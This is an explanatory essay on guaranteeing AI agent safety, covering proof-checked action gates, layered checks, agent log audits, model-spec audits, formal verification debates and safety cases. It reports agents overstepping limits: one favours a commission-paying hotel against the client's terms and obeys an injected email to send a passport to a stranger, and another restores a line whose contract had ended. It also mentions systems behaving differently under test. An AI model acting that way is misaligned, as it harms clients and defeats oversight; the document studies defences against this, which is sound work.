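*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives a positive result for an AI agent that acts for someone else, perhaps through a company whose software the client can't inspect. The parties write their agreement as formulas. Before each action, such as a payment, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the agreement in every case that a model of the tools allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The check doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or on the agent's goals.

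In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It first tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission, and the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address. It tries to do so, and the Airlock rejects that too, without having to recognise the email as an attack.

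The main theorem is that the world stays safe, in a sense the parties have defined, from the start of the contract until it closes. It depends on six assumptions, and a proof can supply only some of them:

| Assumption | What must be true | What a proof can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | Trust in the logic and in the checker as built |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can really produce | Evidence about outside services |
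| Initialisation and control | The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own routine keeps it there | Little, once the models are right |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs as specified and carries out exactly the action it checked | Evidence about the software and machine in use |
| Fidelity | The records remain a true description of the world | Evidence that banks, hotels and others behave as described |
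| Adequacy | Whenever the records comply, the world is safe | Agreement that "safe" means what the parties want |

Ciliberto and colleagues add a seventh assumption, isolation, under which the agent can act only through the Airlock. With this assumption, the argument holds for every agent, however hostile. A sandbox can provide isolation, but someone has to check that the agent has no other way out of it.

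Fidelity and adequacy most need outside evidence. For example, if a hotel adds a charge above the agreed maximum, and the records show 1,950 euros while the family pays 2,050, fidelity has failed even though every proof was correct.

The example also has a gap in adequacy because the formula for the goal, as printed, doesn't mention a destination. It requires a granted visa and a booked hotel for each of the three nights, so three nights in three different cities would satisfy it and release the agency's fee of 300 euros. A real contract would presumably name the place. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms, and they compare the relation between records and the world to Jackson's relation between specification and requirement.

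The theorem qualifies for the grade "proved of a model" because the proofs are public and Lean, a widely used proof checker, has checked them. The travel session is an illustration, so it adds no evidence from operation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work. An agent that does nothing stays within the budget until the deadline, when the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the fee.

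### Three layers for language-model agents

Proof-Carrying Contracts can treat the agent as a black box because the parties have formulas for what it may do. Many requirements on language-model agents have no such formula, and researchers disagree about how to organise the checks. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that the checks must come in three layers. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. They derive the layers from three desiderata:

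- A check of the plan against the user's intent and the rules must happen before the robot acts, using only what is known before it observes anything.
- A check that conditions are suitable needs sensor data, which exist only once the robot is at work. One room, for example, may be closed for a clinical procedure.
- A check on movement, such as avoiding a resident in the corridor, depends on the path the robot actually takes.

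Since the information arrives at three different times, they conclude that fewer than three separately certified stages can't be enough.

The argument is a good one for checking at three times, but it doesn't justify the phrase "structurally required." Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that makes the three checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so no design could be a counterexample. They do have a practical reason for wanting visible boundaries, since an outsider can't measure the error rate of a stage that can't be examined separately.

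The first desideratum is also doubtful, because whether an action is permitted can depend on an observation. The caregiver tells the robot not to disturb residents during rest periods. The first layer can use a timetable to reject a visit at two o'clock, but only a sensor can show that a resident has fallen asleep at four.

Bensalem and colleagues also give formulas for the probability that all three layers do their job. The most cautious one uses the same worst-case rule as ScenicProver, so layers that succeed with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 all succeed with a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94. A second formula, meant to be tighter, adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and it is wrong as printed. Suppose all three layers use the same language model, which in 10 per cent of runs makes all three fail at once. Each layer succeeds with probability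 0.9, and each of the three pairs fails together with probability 0.1. The formula gives

0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1

so the system would be certain to be safe, when it really fails in one run in ten. The formula leaves out the probability that all three fail together, which must be subtracted. The mistake matters most for layers that share a model, a situation Bensalem and colleagues discuss as a problem for estimating these bounds. They describe the bounds as a target "rather than deployable certificates", because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's runs.

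### What an agent's log can establish

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) starts from 456 recorded conversations in which language models acted as customer service agents for a simulated telephone company. Of these, 231 failed under the benchmark's own scoring, which is based on the final outcome.

A good outcome can hide a broken rule. In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. Huang therefore added more checks, one at a time:

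| Checks applied | Runs flagged by at least one |
|---|---|
| Benchmark outcome | 231 |
| + rules on the agent's actions | 391 |
| + whether the agent's information supported the action | 401 |
| + a monitor trained to predict failure | 407 |

Of the 225 runs that the benchmark passed, the rule check alone flagged 160. A flag doesn't prove harm, but these figures show that a success rate is a poor measure of rule compliance. The 49 runs without a flag may still have broken rules, since the checks cover only those that someone has written down. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 runs, compared with about 93 expected by chance. Huang doesn't count this as confirmation, because the monitor was trained on the same labels.

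Huang records each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, and notes the kind of claim behind it. A count over these 456 runs is a claim about this test suite. A gate that refuses to restore a line after the agent has seen that its contract ended can give an exact guarantee if every request to restore a line passes through it. The gate can enforce "never restore the line" but not "run a diagnostic after every repair", because it can only refuse actions, not make them happen. The guarantee also applies to the contract as recorded, which may be out of date.

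### Audits against published behaviour specifications

Some language model developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These are requirement lists, and outsiders can test models against them.

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues split the documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour, had a program write prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found that compliance differed by up to 20 per cent between providers. Their minimum standard was that a developer's model should comply when judged by that developer's own model. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the model and its judge may share a misreading of the document.

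In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in the specifications themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a company's profits against fairness. The answers of 12 models diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models broke the company's specification far more often in the cases with strong disagreement, and some of these cases exposed contradictions or gaps in the text. When two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, no answer complies with both. The obstacle and lorry rules have the same fault, because no braking program could satisfy them together.

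Both audits earn the grade "tested", but only for the models of 2025. Developers have since released newer ones, so the figures don't describe what people use today. The number of prompts per statement also matters. If an auditor tries 20 independent prompts and finds no violation, the true violation rate could still be about 14 per cent.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A group including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wants developers of powerful systems to go beyond such tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

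The argument for proofs is that they cover more cases than tests. This matters more for a capable system, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. The proposal also divides the work sensibly, because an untrusted AI system can search for the proof while people need to trust only the model, the specification and a small checker. Proof-Carrying Contracts applies the same plan to single actions.

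Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main objections. A proof gives certainty about symbols, and that certainty extends to the world only as far as the model is accurate. He argues that there is no prospect of an accurate enough model for the threats that worry people most. For example, nobody can calculate from a DNA sequence what a new virus would do to a human population. Even a perfect model would need more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make.

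Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the world model, but they reply that the model doesn't have to predict everything. As a precaution, it can allow more outcomes than could really happen, and it can include probabilities where the facts are uncertain. Experts can inspect the model and argue about it, which they can't do with the reasons inside a neural network.

The reply works where people can replace a hard requirement with one that is easier to prove. Proving that a DNA synthesiser never makes a dangerous sequence would require a theory of biology. Engineers could plausibly prove instead that it makes only sequences on an approved list, since they would need a model of just the machine and its software. The machine would then also refuse useful sequences that nobody has approved yet. Nobody has proposed a comparable list for a general assistant that gives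 advice to millions of people, so Dickson's objection still applies in that case.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A developer usually ends up with evidence of several grades and has to explain what it supports as a whole. A safety case gives that explanation. Its common form, described in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has three elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim.

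Suppose the telephone company claims that its agent never restores a line whose contract has ended. An invented safety case might rest on three smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Every request to restore a line passes through the gate | Review of the permissions in version 2.4 | Implemented |
| The gate refuses if the customer record shows an ended contract | Proof about the gate's program | Proved of a model |
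| The record shows the end of a contract on the day it ends | Check of 500 past contracts, of which 3 appeared late | Tested |

The main claim would follow if all three were true, but the third is false for 3 contracts in 500. The company therefore can't claim "never", however good the proof in the second row is. It can correct the records, or claim only that the agent never restores a line whose record shows an ended contract.

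Small doubts about individual assumptions also add up. The theorem about Proof-Carrying Contracts holds only if all six of its assumptions are true. If the parties are 99 per cent sure of each, in the worst case they can be only 94 per cent sure of all six. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest labelling each condition in the argument as proved, assigned to a responsible party, mitigated by measures such as monitoring, or accepted as a risk. For example, a bank might be responsible for refusing payments without the right credentials. The labels show whom to ask about a condition, but assigning responsibility for a condition doesn't make it true.

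The argument can fail even if each piece of evidence is sound. A team may count one source twice, as it would by treating Huang's monitor and the benchmark as independent evidence. The system may also change after the review. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without the application owner having any control. They also describe arguments by comparison, in which a team argues that a new system is "no worse than baseline". Such a comparison can't show that the new system is safe unless someone has established that the old one was.

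People can also write a safety case to support a conclusion they have already reached. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct, and that its preparers had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the listed hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified.
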